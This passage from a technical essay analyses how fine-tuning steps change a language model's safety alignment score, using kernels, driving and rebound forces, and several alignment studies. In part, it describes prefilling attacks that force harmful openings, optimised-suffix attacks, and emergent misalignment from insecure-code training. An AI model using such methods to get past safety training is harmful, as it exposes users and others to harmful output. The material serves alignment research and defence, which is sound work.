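To first order, $\Delta S$ depends on $\Delta z$ only through its dot product with $c$, so any shift at right angles to $c$ leaves $S$ unchanged. A uniform shift of all logits is one example. Another, in the one-token case, is $\Delta z_o = (0.04, -0.04, 0, 0)$, which raises the probability of "Sorry" by 0.004 and lowers that of "I" by the same amount. The model refuses as often as before, but someone who tracked only the probability of "Sorry" would wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

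Huang and colleagues write this as an exact split of the first-order change in the one-token case:

$$\Delta \pi = \Delta\pi^+ \, (\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-) \; + \; \pi^+ \Delta\tilde\pi^+ + \pi^- \Delta\tilde\pi^- .$$

Only the first term changes $S$, because it moves probability between the aligned and the non-aligned tokens. The other terms rearrange probability within each group, which changes $c$ and so can alter how later steps affect $S$. Their explanation of why models relearn quickly depends on this effect on later steps.

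The contrast vector $c$ has an entry of zero for any token that occurs equally often in aligned and non-aligned answers, which makes it more discriminating than a list of refusal phrases. Its entry for "I" also changes with the prompt, because "I" may be a strong sign of refusal on one prompt and a weak one on another. However, the model's outputs at a single position are not enough to determine $c$, because it depends on how all the possible answers would end.

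### Adding the training example

The last step is to insert the logit change from the training example, $\Delta z_{o,m} = \eta \sum_l K_{m,l}(p_l - \pi_{u,l})$. The result is Huang and colleagues' Lemma 2.8, written here for supervised fine-tuning:

$$\Delta S = \eta \; \mathbb{E}_{x_o} \sum_m \sum_{y_{<m}} \pi_m^{<}(y_{<m}) \; \pi_m^+ \pi_m^- \sum_l c_m^\top K_{m,l} \, (p_l - \pi_{u,l}) + O(\eta^2).$$

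Only the kernel connects the answers the model would write on the evaluation prompt (index $m$) with the developer's completion on the training prompt (index $l$). Their lemma has the more general $-G_l$ in place of $p_l - \pi_{u,l}$, where $G_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at training position $l$. The lemma therefore also covers other losses on a fixed completion, and they suggest it as a starting point for methods such as direct preference optimisation. For supervised fine-tuning, they separate $p_l$ from $\pi_{u,l}$, which produces the driving and rebound forces.

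The lemma assumes a relatively stable kernel, meaning that the relative strengths of coupling between examples stay about the same during fine-tuning. A single step doesn't need this assumption, because any change in the kernel during the step contributes only at order $\eta^2$. We need it to use the formula over many steps without recomputing the kernel.

### Why the first tokens matter most

At every position, the prefix probabilities sum to 1 (if we pad finished answers to full length), so they can't by themselves give early positions more total weight. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier tokens have larger prefix probabilities, because the product has fewer factors. This is true of each individual prefix, but there are far fewer short prefixes than long ones.

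The extra weight comes from $\pi_m^+\pi_m^-$. For one prompt, the average of $\pi_m^+$ over the prefixes the model would write is the same at every position, namely the prompt's own score $S_x$. It follows that

$$\text{average of } \pi_m^+\pi_m^- = S_x(1 - S_x) - \mathrm{Var}(\pi_m^+).$$

The variance is zero for the empty prefix. It can't decrease as the answer grows, because each token can only add information about the outcome. So the average of $\pi_m^+\pi_m^-$ never rises from one position to the next, and it reaches zero once the outcome is certain. In the example with $q = (0.95, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05)$, the average drops from 0.157 before the first token to 0.067 after it.

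Experiments with real models give a rough idea of how fast this happens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to base models without safety training and forced the answers to begin with a refusal phrase. They used GPT-4 to classify the finished answers as harmful or harmless. The share of harmless answers after a given prefix estimates $\pi^+$ after that prefix, averaged over prompts. The table gives each share and the value of $\pi^+\pi^-$ calculated from it.

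| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B: harmless answers | $\pi^+\pi^-$ | Gemma-7B: harmless answers | $\pi^+\pi^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.4% | 0.215 | 14.6% | 0.125 |
| "I apologize" | 85.6% | 0.123 | 85.9% | 0.121 |
| "I am unable" | 91.9% | 0.074 | 96.1% | 0.037 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 97.9% | 0.021 | 99.0% | 0.010 |

These products are upper limits on the average of $\pi^+\pi^-$ across prompts. If a model always refuses some prompts and always answers others, $\pi^+\pi^-$ is zero for every prompt, but the product calculated from the overall share is positive. Still, the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" reduce the limit for Llama by a factor of ten. For Gemma, "I apologize" hardly changes the limit, because the completion goes from probably harmful to probably harmless and is about equally uncertain in both cases.

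The first token doesn't always matter most. If a model began every answer by restating the request, the opening tokens would be the same in aligned and non-aligned answers, so the contrast vector would be zero there, even if it were uncertain whether the answer would turn out to be aligned. In the models that Qi and colleagues tested, aligned and non-aligned answers diverge right at the start. On the same harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

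Apart from how much a logit shift at each position affects $S$, training also tends to produce larger shifts at early positions. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens of the harmful answers than at later ones. This is because the model initially assigned low probability to starting to comply, but fairly high probability to continuing once it had started. In the formula, the residual is large at the first training positions and small at the rest.

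Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that if the model gives the next token in the training text a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the squared norm of the softmax Jacobian is below $2\varepsilon$, so the gradient at that position is small. They also measured the probabilities that two base Llama models gave to successive tokens of refusals and of harmful answers. These rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5, well below the near-certainty the proof assumes, so late positions should still receive some training signal.

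A completion can be almost certain to be aligned even when its next token is uncertain. After "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", for example, many different sentences may be likely to come next, but the answer is still almost certain to be harmless. In that case $\pi^+\pi^-$ is close to zero although the softmax Jacobian is not. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a related result, that the gradient in alignment training concentrates on the positions where the harmfulness of the output is decided and vanishes beyond them.

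The starting probability also mattered in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning run. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The middle two steps raised it most, by 54 percentage points against 21 for the first two, but the first two changed the log-odds slightly more (2.9 against 2.4). We would expect this pattern if $\pi^+\pi^-$ is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. The run is only loosely comparable to a single small step on one example, because each step used a batch of 64 examples and was far too big for the first-order formula.

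### What the score leaves out

Users who can write the first words of the model's answer can force a prefix that the model would almost never produce. Qi and colleagues forced the opening tokens of harmful answers, and as the forced opening grew longer, the rate of harmful completions from aligned models rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. At 50%, $\pi^+\pi^-$ is at its maximum of 0.25, so a training step could have a large effect on what happens after such a prefix. But that effect would contribute very little to $S$, because the prefix probability is close to zero.

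They explain the weakness itself the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises what would come next. The formula can include such attacks if we treat the forced words as part of the evaluation prompt, which gives those prefixes a probability of 1. The resulting $S$ measures something other than the original $S$ does, and the two can move in different directions.

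A different training method can affect the later positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a staged version, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly on average over three models. It was also more robust to forced openings. Testing only on ordinary prompts could easily have hidden much of this difference.

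### Two other ways to read the formula

The term for a single position, $q^\top B_o \Delta z_o$, has a familiar statistical form. Writing it out gives

$$\sum_i \pi_{o,i} \, q(i) \, \Delta z_{o,i} - \Big( \sum_i \pi_{o,i} \, q(i) \Big) \Big( \sum_i \pi_{o,i} \, \Delta z_{o,i} \Big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{i \sim \pi_o}\big( q(i), \Delta z_{o,i} \big).$$

This is the covariance between a token's chance $q$ of leading to an aligned answer and its logit change $\Delta z$, when we draw the token from the model's distribution. In the one-token example, the average of $q \, \Delta z$ is 0.0035, the average of $q$ is 0.2 and the average of $\Delta z$ is $-0.0135$, so the covariance is $0.0035 + 0.0027 = 0.0062$, as before.

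The covariance is zero if all tokens have the same $q$, as they do once the outcome is settled, or if all logits change by the same amount. Otherwise $S$ rises when the step favours tokens with an above-average chance of a good ending, even if none of them looks like a refusal. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) uses the same identity for the entropy of the next-token distribution, with $-\log \pi_i$ in place of $q(i)$. When the paper divides the vocabulary into two classes with total probabilities $s$ and $1-s$, one part of the entropy change has the factor $s(1-s)$, the counterpart of $\pi^+\pi^-$.

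The second reading covers the whole formula at once. $S$ is a function of the parameters, and the step changes them by $-\eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u$, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta S = -\eta \; \nabla_\theta S \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u + O(\eta^2).$$

This is the same quantity as in Lemma 2.8. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta S = \mathbb{E}_{x_o} \sum_m \sum_{y_{<m}} \pi_m^{<} \, \pi_m^+ \pi_m^- \, J_{o,m}^\top c_m, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u = -\sum_l J_{u,l}^\top (p_l - \pi_{u,l}),$$

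and multiplying the two produces the terms $c_m^\top J_{o,m} J_{u,l}^\top (p_l - \pi_{u,l})$, in which $J_{o,m} J_{u,l}^\top$ is the kernel $K_{m,l}$. The kernel appears only because we split each gradient by position and token. If all we want is the total effect, we can leave the gradients whole.

On this account, a training example lowers $S$ when $\nabla_\theta S$ and the gradient of the example's loss point in similar directions. Adding a term $\lambda \nabla_\theta S$ to the step direction could counteract this. To first order, it keeps $S$ from falling only if $\lambda$ is at least $\nabla_\theta S \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u / \|\nabla_\theta S\|^2$. This threshold differs between examples and changes during training. This may partly explain why *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026), which adds an alignment term of this kind to fine-tuning,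 finds that no fixed weight reliably resolves the conflict between the two objectives.

### Estimating the change from sampled answers

The gradient of $S$ looks hard to compute, since it involves every possible answer. But $\nabla_\theta \pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$, so we can write it as an average over answers that the model samples:

$$\nabla_\theta S = \mathbb{E}_{x_o} \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \Big[ \big( \mathbb{I}[(x_o, y) \in \mathcal{A}] - b \big) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_o) \Big].$$

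Reinforcement learning uses the same expression when a judge rewards only the finished text. The constant $b$ doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Setting $b$ near $S$ usually reduces the noise.

To estimate the effect of one training example, sample $N$ answers to the evaluation prompts and have the judge label them. Then take the inner product of $-\eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u$ with the gradient of each answer's log-probability. To first order this product is the change in that log-probability, so there is an even simpler procedure. Take the step, score the *same* answers again, and compute

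$$\Delta S \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( \mathbb{I}[(x_i, y_i) \in \mathcal{A}] - b \big) \, \Delta \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Neither version requires the $V \times V$ kernel or the two posteriors.

In the one-token example with $b = 0.2$ and 1,000 samples, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.0004, for an effect of 0.0062. If we instead sampled 1,000 new answers before the step and another 1,000 after it, and compared the two shares of aligned answers, the standard error would be about 0.018, almost three times the effect. Rescoring is much more precise because its noise shrinks as the step gets smaller, while the noise from fresh sampling does not.

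This estimator is a derivation, not a published measurement. Huang and colleagues describe the kernel and the posteriors as intractable to measure at language-model scale, and their experiments test qualitative predictions instead. Several things could go wrong in practice. The log-probability of a long answer is a sum over many tokens, most of which have no bearing on the outcome but still add noise. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes the related point that, under mild assumptions, longer answers have systematically more influence on the gradient when training uses a reward for the finished text. If aligned answers are very rare, a sample may contain none. At a typical learning rate, the changes in log-probability may be smaller than the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic.

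Researchers already use something close to this inner product to find harmful training data. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied emergent misalignment with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They asked models fine-tuned on the insecure code questions unrelated to programming, and kept the answers that a judge model rated clearly misaligned. They compared the gradient of each code example with the gradients of these answers. For a fine-tuned Mistral model, a random insecure example's gradient had a higher average similarity to the answers' gradients than a random secure example's did 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%. Chance would give 50%.

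The method is related to $\nabla_\theta S$ because, for a single prompt, the average gradient of the log-probability over all the non-aligned answers a model samples is exactly $-\nabla_\theta S / (1 - S)$. But Reddy and colleagues used heavily compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of the network, and they kept only clear cases of misalignment. They also computed the gradients after fine-tuning, whereas the formula uses gradients at the parameters where the step begins. Their score ranks examples but doesn't predict how much $S$ will change.

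To test whether the ranking is useful, they took a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses from an existing dataset. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an attack that appends an optimised string to harmful requests. This is better evidence than the comparison of code examples because it shows that removing the examples changes behaviour, though it concerns a whole training run rather than one gradient step.

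Older attribution methods use similar products. As *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains, TracIn multiplies the gradient of a training example's loss by that of a test example's loss, and adds up the products over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. With one checkpoint and one chosen answer as the test example, the result is the change in log-probability that the previous section derived for that answer, apart from any averaging over tokens. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients so that long answers don't dominate. The cosine keeps the sign of the effect but discards its size, so an example that the model already predicts almost perfectly can have a high cosine and still leave $S$ practically unchanged.

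## What the training target adds and what the model's own prediction subtracts

The residual $p_l - \pi_{u,l}$ in Lemma 2.8 is a difference, so the formula for $\Delta S$ splits into a part that depends on the training target and a part that depends on the model's own prediction at the same position. Huang and colleagues call the first part the *driving force* and the second the *rebound force*. The split is only algebra, but it helps explain the surprising result that a training step on an aligned completion can make aligned completions less likely.

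### The two parts of the formula

At position $m$ of an answer to the evaluation prompt, the sum over training positions becomes

$$\sum_l c_m^\top K_{m,l}\,(p_l - \pi_{u,l}) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_l c_m^\top K_{m,l}\, p_l}_{F_m^{\text{drive}}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_l c_m^\top K_{m,l}\, \pi_{u,l}\Big)}_{F_m^{\text{rebound}}} .$$

The driving force is positive if the target, once the kernel has carried it over to the evaluation position, favours tokens typical of aligned answers over tokens typical of non-aligned ones. The rebound force applies the same calculation to the model's prediction and reverses the sign. Putting both into Lemma 2.8 and averaging over the training data $\mathcal{D}$ gives Theorem 2.9, the main result of Huang and colleagues:

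$$\Delta \bar S = \eta \; \mathbb{E}_{x_o} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x_u, y_u) \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_m \sum_{y_{<m}} \pi_m^{<}(y_{<m}) \; \pi_m^+ \pi_m^- \left( F_m^{\text{drive}} + F_m^{\text{rebound}} \right) + O(\eta^2).$$

In their paper the rebound force looks more complicated, because they also split the model's prediction at the training position into an aligned and a non-aligned posterior. Let $\pi_{u,l}^+$ be the probability that the model would finish the training prefix with an aligned answer, and let $\tilde\pi_{u,l}^+$ and $\tilde\pi_{u,l}^-$ be the two posteriors there. Their expression is

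$$F_m^{\text{rebound}} = \sum_l \Big( -\pi_{u,l}^+ \, (\tilde\pi_m^+ - \tilde\pi_m^-)^\top K_{m,l} \, \tilde\pi_{u,l}^+ \; + \; \pi_{u,l}^- \, (\tilde\pi_m^- - \tilde\pi_m^+)^\top K_{m,l} \, \tilde\pi_{u,l}^- \Big).$$

The contrast vector has the opposite sign in the second term, so that term equals $-\pi_{u,l}^- \, c_m^\top K_{m,l} \, \tilde\pi_{u,l}^-$. Both terms then share the factor $-c_m^\top K_{m,l}$, and the remaining factors sum to $\pi_{u,l}^+ \tilde\pi_{u,l}^+ + \pi_{u,l}^- \tilde\pi_{u,l}^-$, which equals $\pi_{u,l}$. The long expression is therefore $-\sum_l c_m^\top K_{m,l} \, \pi_{u,l}$, as above.

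The two training-side posteriors depend on which answers to the *training* prompt count as aligned, but their weighted sum doesn't, so the judge's verdicts affect $\Delta S$ only through the evaluation prompts. For example, we can calculate how training on a cooking question with an ordinary answer affects refusals without deciding whether the recipe is "aligned".

### One example or a whole dataset

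For a single training example, the residual is $e_y - \pi_{u,l}$, where $y$ is the developer's next token. Theorem 2.9 replaces $e_y$ with a full distribution $p_l$ because it describes the average step over a dataset.

Training completions that share a prompt and their first $l-1$ tokens have the same prediction $\pi_{u,l}$ and the same kernel $K_{m,l}$, because the causal mask hides everything from position $l$ onwards. Only their one-hot targets can differ, and the average of those targets is $p_l$, the distribution of the next token in the data. If seven of ten refusals to a prompt begin with "Sorry" and three with "I", then $p_1$ gives 0.7 to "Sorry" and 0.3 to "I".

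Many fine-tuning sets have only one completion per prompt. Every $p_l$ computed from such a set is one-hot, and the averaging is over different prompts, whose kernels differ. The smooth $p_l$ then describes the wider population from which the developer drew the data. This matters because individual steps can each change $S$ even when their average leaves it unchanged.

### What the word "force" suggests

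Huang and colleagues describe the rebound force as "internal resistance" or "distributional inertia". They take the word "rebound" from earlier work on how fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pre-trained state. The formula has no term that pulls the model back to where it started, although this wording may suggest one.

Suppose the model already predicts the data perfectly, so $\pi_{u,l} = p_l$ at every training position. The rebound force can still be large, but the driving force is equal and opposite, so the average first-order change in $S$ is zero. A model that has learned its refusals this well does not drift back towards compliance while it trains on more of the same refusals. When training stops, $\eta$ is zero, so neither force changes the model.

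The rebound force depends only on the model's current probabilities and current kernel. It has no term for the pre-trained model, so past training can affect it only through those two quantities. Two models with the same probabilities and kernel therefore have the same rebound force, even if one has always refused and the other learned to refuse recently.

There is also a more technical reason not to read too much into either force alone. Adding the same number $s$ to every logit at a position, where $s$ depends on the text and the parameters, leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the loss and the whole course of training stay the same too. But every row of the Jacobian at the training position gains the same vector $g_u$, the gradient of $s$ there. For each training position, the driving force therefore gains $c_m^\top J_{o,m} \, g_u$, and the rebound force loses the same amount because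 $p_l$ sums to 1. (The matching change at the evaluation position drops out because the entries of $c_m$ sum to zero.) Two models that behave identically throughout training can therefore have different driving and rebound forces, although the total of the two forces is the same in both models.

Ren avoids this problem by using the word "force" differently. In his "force analysis", the force comes from the whole gap between the target and the prediction, and the kernel and the normalising matrix $A_o$ then modify it.

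For the same reason, it is hard to remove one force and keep the other. Huang and colleagues reason that fine-tuning on text unrelated to safety makes the driving force small and so isolates the rebound force. But both forces pass through the same kernel. If the unrelated text couples only weakly to the evaluation prompts, both forces are small, and if the model already predicts the text well, they cancel. The argument works if the model has also started refusing ordinary requests, because it then predicts refusals on the unrelated text where the targets have none. Such over-refusal is quite possible after safety training, but it is an ordinary prediction error that the new data corrects.

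### Which way the rebound force points

With an arbitrary kernel the rebound force can have either sign in any state. To get a definite answer, Huang and colleagues consider the identity kernel, $K = I$. As we saw, a multiple of the identity is what results from training only an untied output layer. Assume also that answers are a single token long and that the model has the same probabilities $\pi$ at the training and evaluation positions. The two posteriors then have no tokens in common, and

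$$F^{\text{rebound}} = -c^\top \pi = -\pi^+ \sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 + \pi^- \sum_j (\tilde\pi_j^-)^2 .$$

A sum of squared probabilities measures how *narrow* a distribution is. It is 1 if a single token has all the probability and $1/n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. One dataset that Huang and colleagues use has ten refusal sentences. Four begin with "I'm", two with "Sorry", two with "I", and one each with "Unfortunately" and "Apologies". If a model chooses each sentence with equal probability and we treat each first word as one token, the sum for the first position is 0.26. The sum is 1 if the model always uses the same refusal.

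If the two posteriors are equally narrow, with sum $q$, the rebound force is $(1 - 2S)\,q$. It pushes $S$ down if $S$ is above one half and up if $S$ is below one half. This is the basis for Huang and colleagues' claim that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned states are both easy to reverse. The effect on $S$ also includes the factor $\pi^+\pi^- = S(1-S)$, so it is proportional to $S(1-S)(1-2S)$. Its magnitude is largest at about $S = 0.79$ and $S = 0.21$. The rebound force changes the log-odds most when $S$ is close to 0 or 1, where its effect on $S$ falls to zero.

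The turning point moves away from one half when the posteriors are unequal. If a model has one way to refuse and ten equally likely ways to comply, the sums of squares are 1 for refusing and 0.1 for complying, and the rebound force becomes negative once $S$ exceeds 0.09. With ten ways to refuse and one way to comply, the force stays positive until $S$ reaches 0.91. So a narrow set of refusals should give a stronger downward push than a varied one. Huang and colleagues test this prediction with training sets that differ in diversity.

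In longer answers, most tokens can appear in both posteriors. Multiplying out $-c^\top\pi$ then gives a term in addition to the sums of squares, $(\pi^+ - \pi^-) \, \tilde\pi^{+\top} \tilde\pi^-$. This term has the opposite sign to $(1-2S)\,q$, so overlap between the posteriors weakens the rebound force. This is expected, since overlap also shrinks the contrast vector.

### When an aligned target lowers the score

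Suppose a model already refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, nearly always starting with "I". Its probabilities for "Sorry", "I" and "Sure" are $\pi = (0.009, 0.891, 0.1)$, and the first two count as aligned. The kernel $K$ is the identity matrix, the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$, and training and evaluation are at the same position.

The aligned posterior is $(0.01, 0.99, 0)$ and the non-aligned posterior is $(0, 0, 1)$, so $c = (0.01, 0.99, -1)$. The rebound force is $-c^\top\pi = -0.782$ for any target. With a one-hot target, the driving force is the target token's entry in $c$. The change in $S$ is $\eta \, \pi^+\pi^- = 0.009$ times the sum of the two forces.

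| Training target | Driving force | Rebound force | Sum | Change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (aligned, rare) | 0.010 | −0.782 | −0.772 | −0.0069 |
| "I" (aligned, common) | 0.990 | −0.782 | 0.208 | +0.0019 |
| "Sure" (non-aligned) | −1.000 | −0.782 | −1.782 | −0.0160 |

Training on "I" raises $S$ from 0.900 to about 0.902, but training on "Sorry" lowers it to about 0.893. Although "Sorry" begins a good refusal, this drop is over 40% as large as the drop from training on "Sure".

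The residual for "Sorry" is $(0.991, -0.891, -0.1)$. It lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so it mostly lowers "I", the model's usual refusal. The logit of "I" drops by 0.089 and that of "Sure" by only 0.01. To first order, "I" loses 0.0086 of probability. "Sorry" gains only 0.0016 despite its large rise in logit, because its initial probability is so low. The remaining 0.0069 goes to "Sure", because its logit fell by less than the probability-weighted average.

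This loss would be temporary if the developer kept training on "Sorry". With the same kernel, repeating the step lowers $S$ to about 0.78 after 21 steps, when "Sorry" has a probability of about 0.2. Further steps raise $S$ towards 1. The loss also depends on what else is in the data. A dataset of refusals initially raises $S$ on average if fewer than about 21% of its targets are "Sorry". If the data matched the model's own distribution, with 0.9% "Sorry", 89.1% "I" and 10% "Sure", each step would still change $S$, but the three changes in the table would average to exactly zero.

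The effect occurs only in a model that already refuses often and narrowly. With the identity kernel, an aligned target lowers $S$ only if its entry in $c$ is smaller than $c^\top\pi$. If the rebound force is positive, $c^\top\pi$ is negative and every aligned target raises $S$. The rebound force would usually be positive for a model that rarely refuses, such as one at the start of safety training. But a model that refuses often and narrowly is also plausible, given how uniformly Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its refusals.

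A real network's kernel may weaken or remove this effect. Under the identity kernel, "Sorry" and "I" are no more alike than "Sorry" and "Sure", but the earlier layers of a network probably link tokens that start similar answers. Suppose a push on "Sorry" also moves the logit of "I" by a fraction $k$ of the push, and a push on "I" moves the logit of "Sorry" by the same fraction. The total force on "Sorry" is then $-0.772 + 0.972k$. With $k = 0.4$, the ratio from the earlier coupled-token example, $S$ falls only half as far. Above $k \approx 0.79$, $S$ rises.

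The coupling has to be specific to refusals, though. If all three tokens were coupled by the same $k$, the effect would shrink by the factor $1-k$ but keep its sign, because the entries of the residual sum to zero. It is an empirical question how strongly a real model couples different refusals to each other, compared with refusals to compliance. The three-token example shows only that an aligned training target does not by itself guarantee a higher $S$.

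### Pushing a completion down

Preference training reverses the sign of the update for the rejected response. A supervised step weakens as its target becomes likely, but the downward push on a token, $-(e_y - \pi)$, remains strong when that token is already improbable. In the example, one such step on "Sorry" also lowers "Sure" from 0.100 to 0.093 and raises "I" from 0.891 to 0.899. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that, in a model that trains only its output layer, the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. Whether this helps alignment depends on which answer the model already makes most likely. Ren and Sutherland also ran direct preference optimisation on responses that the model had not written itself. Over eight epochs, the log-probability of the model's top choices, taken at each position of the preferred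 response, rose from −113 to −63, while nearly all the other responses they tracked became less likely, eventually including the preferred one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to the poorly controlled gradient on rejected answers that are already unlikely, rather than to an inherent flaw in preference training. The effect may not last through a whole run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured separately how the upward and downward parts of the gradient moved a model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. In direct preference optimisation, on new prompts from the training distribution, the upward part accounted for most of this movement and the downward part had no clear effect in that direction.

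## Which responses rise and fall when one example is trained

The digit classifier has only ten possible answers, so we can track the probability of each one. On the image of a 9, the step on a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" but not that of the correct label, "9". Ren calls this a pairing effect. If the kernel mostly links each label to itself, the step raises the logit of "4" on every image that couples positively with the training image, whether or not "4" is the correct label for that image.

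In ordinary training, the classifier also trains on 9s labeled "9", and those steps lower the probability of "4" again. Pairs such as 4 and 9 appeared in the classifier's predictions partway through Ren's training run and faded as training converged. After about 30 epochs (passes through the data), the classes that coupled most strongly with a given digit changed little. Huang and colleagues assume this kind of stability for language models.

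Training on other examples can outweigh an example's own label for a while. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and tracked its predictions for a mislabelled point. At first, steps on correctly labelled neighbours moved the predictions towards the true class. As the network learned the neighbours, their residuals shrank, and the predictions turned towards the wrong label. So one example's influence on another can change a lot during training even if the kernel hardly changes.

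### Tracking answers during fine-tuning

A language model has too many possible answers to track them all, so Ren and Sutherland followed the log-probability of a few representative types of response. They drew 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, in which every prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. They then trained the models on the prompts with the preferred answers for several epochs. The models were four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two of Qwen1.5, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion.

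For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared 14 types of *probe responses*. They scored these repeatedly during training and averaged the scores for each type over the 500 prompts. The table shows the main types, with examples for the prompt "How do you cheat in poker?"

| Probe response | Example | Log-probability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained answer | "What do you mean by cheating?" | rises throughout |
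| Rephrasing of the trained answer | "Could you clarify what you mean by cheating?" | rises, then falls |
| Rejected answer | "It's interesting, this isn't a topic that I've studied extensively" | rises, then falls |
| Preferred answer to a prompt in the test set | | rises, then falls |
| Trained answer to another prompt | "Let's take a look at the next month's release schedule." | rises throughout, but more slowly |
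| Unrelated sentence by ChatGPT | "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky" | rises, then falls, generally sooner than the test-set answer |
| Trained answer with its words shuffled | | falls throughout |

Ren says that the trends were quite consistent across the models. The most interesting case for alignment is the rejected answer, which became more likely early in training even though the developer had marked it as worse and never trained on it. Ren gives this as one reason supervised fine-tuning alone may not be enough for alignment, since it initially raises the probability of a wide range of similar answers, good and bad.

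Each curve combines the effects of steps on all 5,000 examples, including the probe's own prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single step. The curves also follow individual responses, so we can't tell from them how the total probability of acceptable answers changed.

### Why a rephrasing gains and then loses

Ren explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar answers, but it also lowers the probability of all other answers, including the similar ones, because probabilities have to sum to one. As the model becomes confident in the trained answer, the first effect weakens until the second is stronger, and similar answers become less likely.

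The weakening upward push only partly explains the curve. The entries of the residual sum to zero at every training position, so the total downward push always weakens by the same amount. But the downward push also moves from one set of tokens to another as the model's probabilities change, and this is enough to produce the curve.

Suppose the model starts its answer to the poker question with "What" 5% of the time, "Could" 5% of the time, and something else 90% of the time, and we treat all the other openings as a single third token. The kernel has ones on the diagonal and a coupling of 0.4 between "What" and "Could". We train on "What" with $\eta = 0.1$. The residual is $(0.95, -0.05, -0.90)$, so nearly all of the downward push falls on the third token, and the log-probability of "Could" increases by about 0.11. If we repeat the step with the same kernel, the probability of "Could" rises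 to about 0.14. By then "What" has just under half of the probability, and the downward push on "Could" has grown with its probability. Further steps lower "Could" towards zero.

This example doesn't explain why Ren's shuffled answers fell from the beginning. Here, a very rare token with no coupling to the others would also gain probability at first, because the average logit falls while the model is still moving away from the third token. It would start to lose probability only when "What" reached about 0.38. The shuffled answers' immediate fall would make sense if most words in the trained answers were already fairly predictable, so that training raised the average logit from the start.

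Training on a whole dataset introduces other possible causes. For example, the residuals that remain later in training may come mostly from examples that couple differently with the probe, as they did for the mislabelled point. Separating these causes would require taking single steps from checkpoints saved before and after the peak.

### An answer learned for another question

The most surprising result in the table is for the answers to other training prompts. A remark about a release schedule doesn't answer a question about poker, but its probability kept rising while the probability of sensible rephrasings of the real answer was already falling.

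The comparison with test-set answers helps explain why. Training-set and test-set answers are both preferred answers from the same dataset, and both are wrong for the poker prompt, but the model trained only on the training-set answers, each paired with its own prompt. Training on "release schedule" after the right prompt also makes it more likely after the wrong one, which adds to the general increase from training on similar answers.

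Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model uses a fact or phrase from one context in another where it is false. Ren gives the example of a model that is asked for Python code to compute an F1 score with the scikit-learn library and imports `fscore`, a function that does not exist in the library. The name may come from a forum post that used "fscore" as casual shorthand. The effect should be strongest when the two prompts are similar, so Ren suggests that more explicit prompts might help.

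The mechanism is plausible, but the measurements don't show that the models produced the wrong answers. If the log-probability of a whole answer rises from −200 to −150, its probability is still about $10^{-65}$, which is too low for the model to ever write it in practice.

The position of the increase within the answer also matters. After the words "Let's take a look at the next month's", the immediately preceding text is the same under either prompt, so the coupling between the two contexts is probably strong. The model may have learned only to complete this sentence when given its opening words. To hallucinate, it has to produce those words itself, and we can't tell from the average over whole answers whether that became more likely. Scoring the first few tokens separately would show this. The `fscore` case fits the account better than a complete misplaced answer does, because the model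 needs to make only one wrong choice in otherwise relevant code.

### Texts by the same model

Ren and Sutherland measured similarity between texts by the norm of the kernel, which sometimes differed from similarity in meaning. They found that two texts written by the same language model can be strongly coupled even when their meanings are unrelated. They wondered whether such texts carry something like a built-in watermark.

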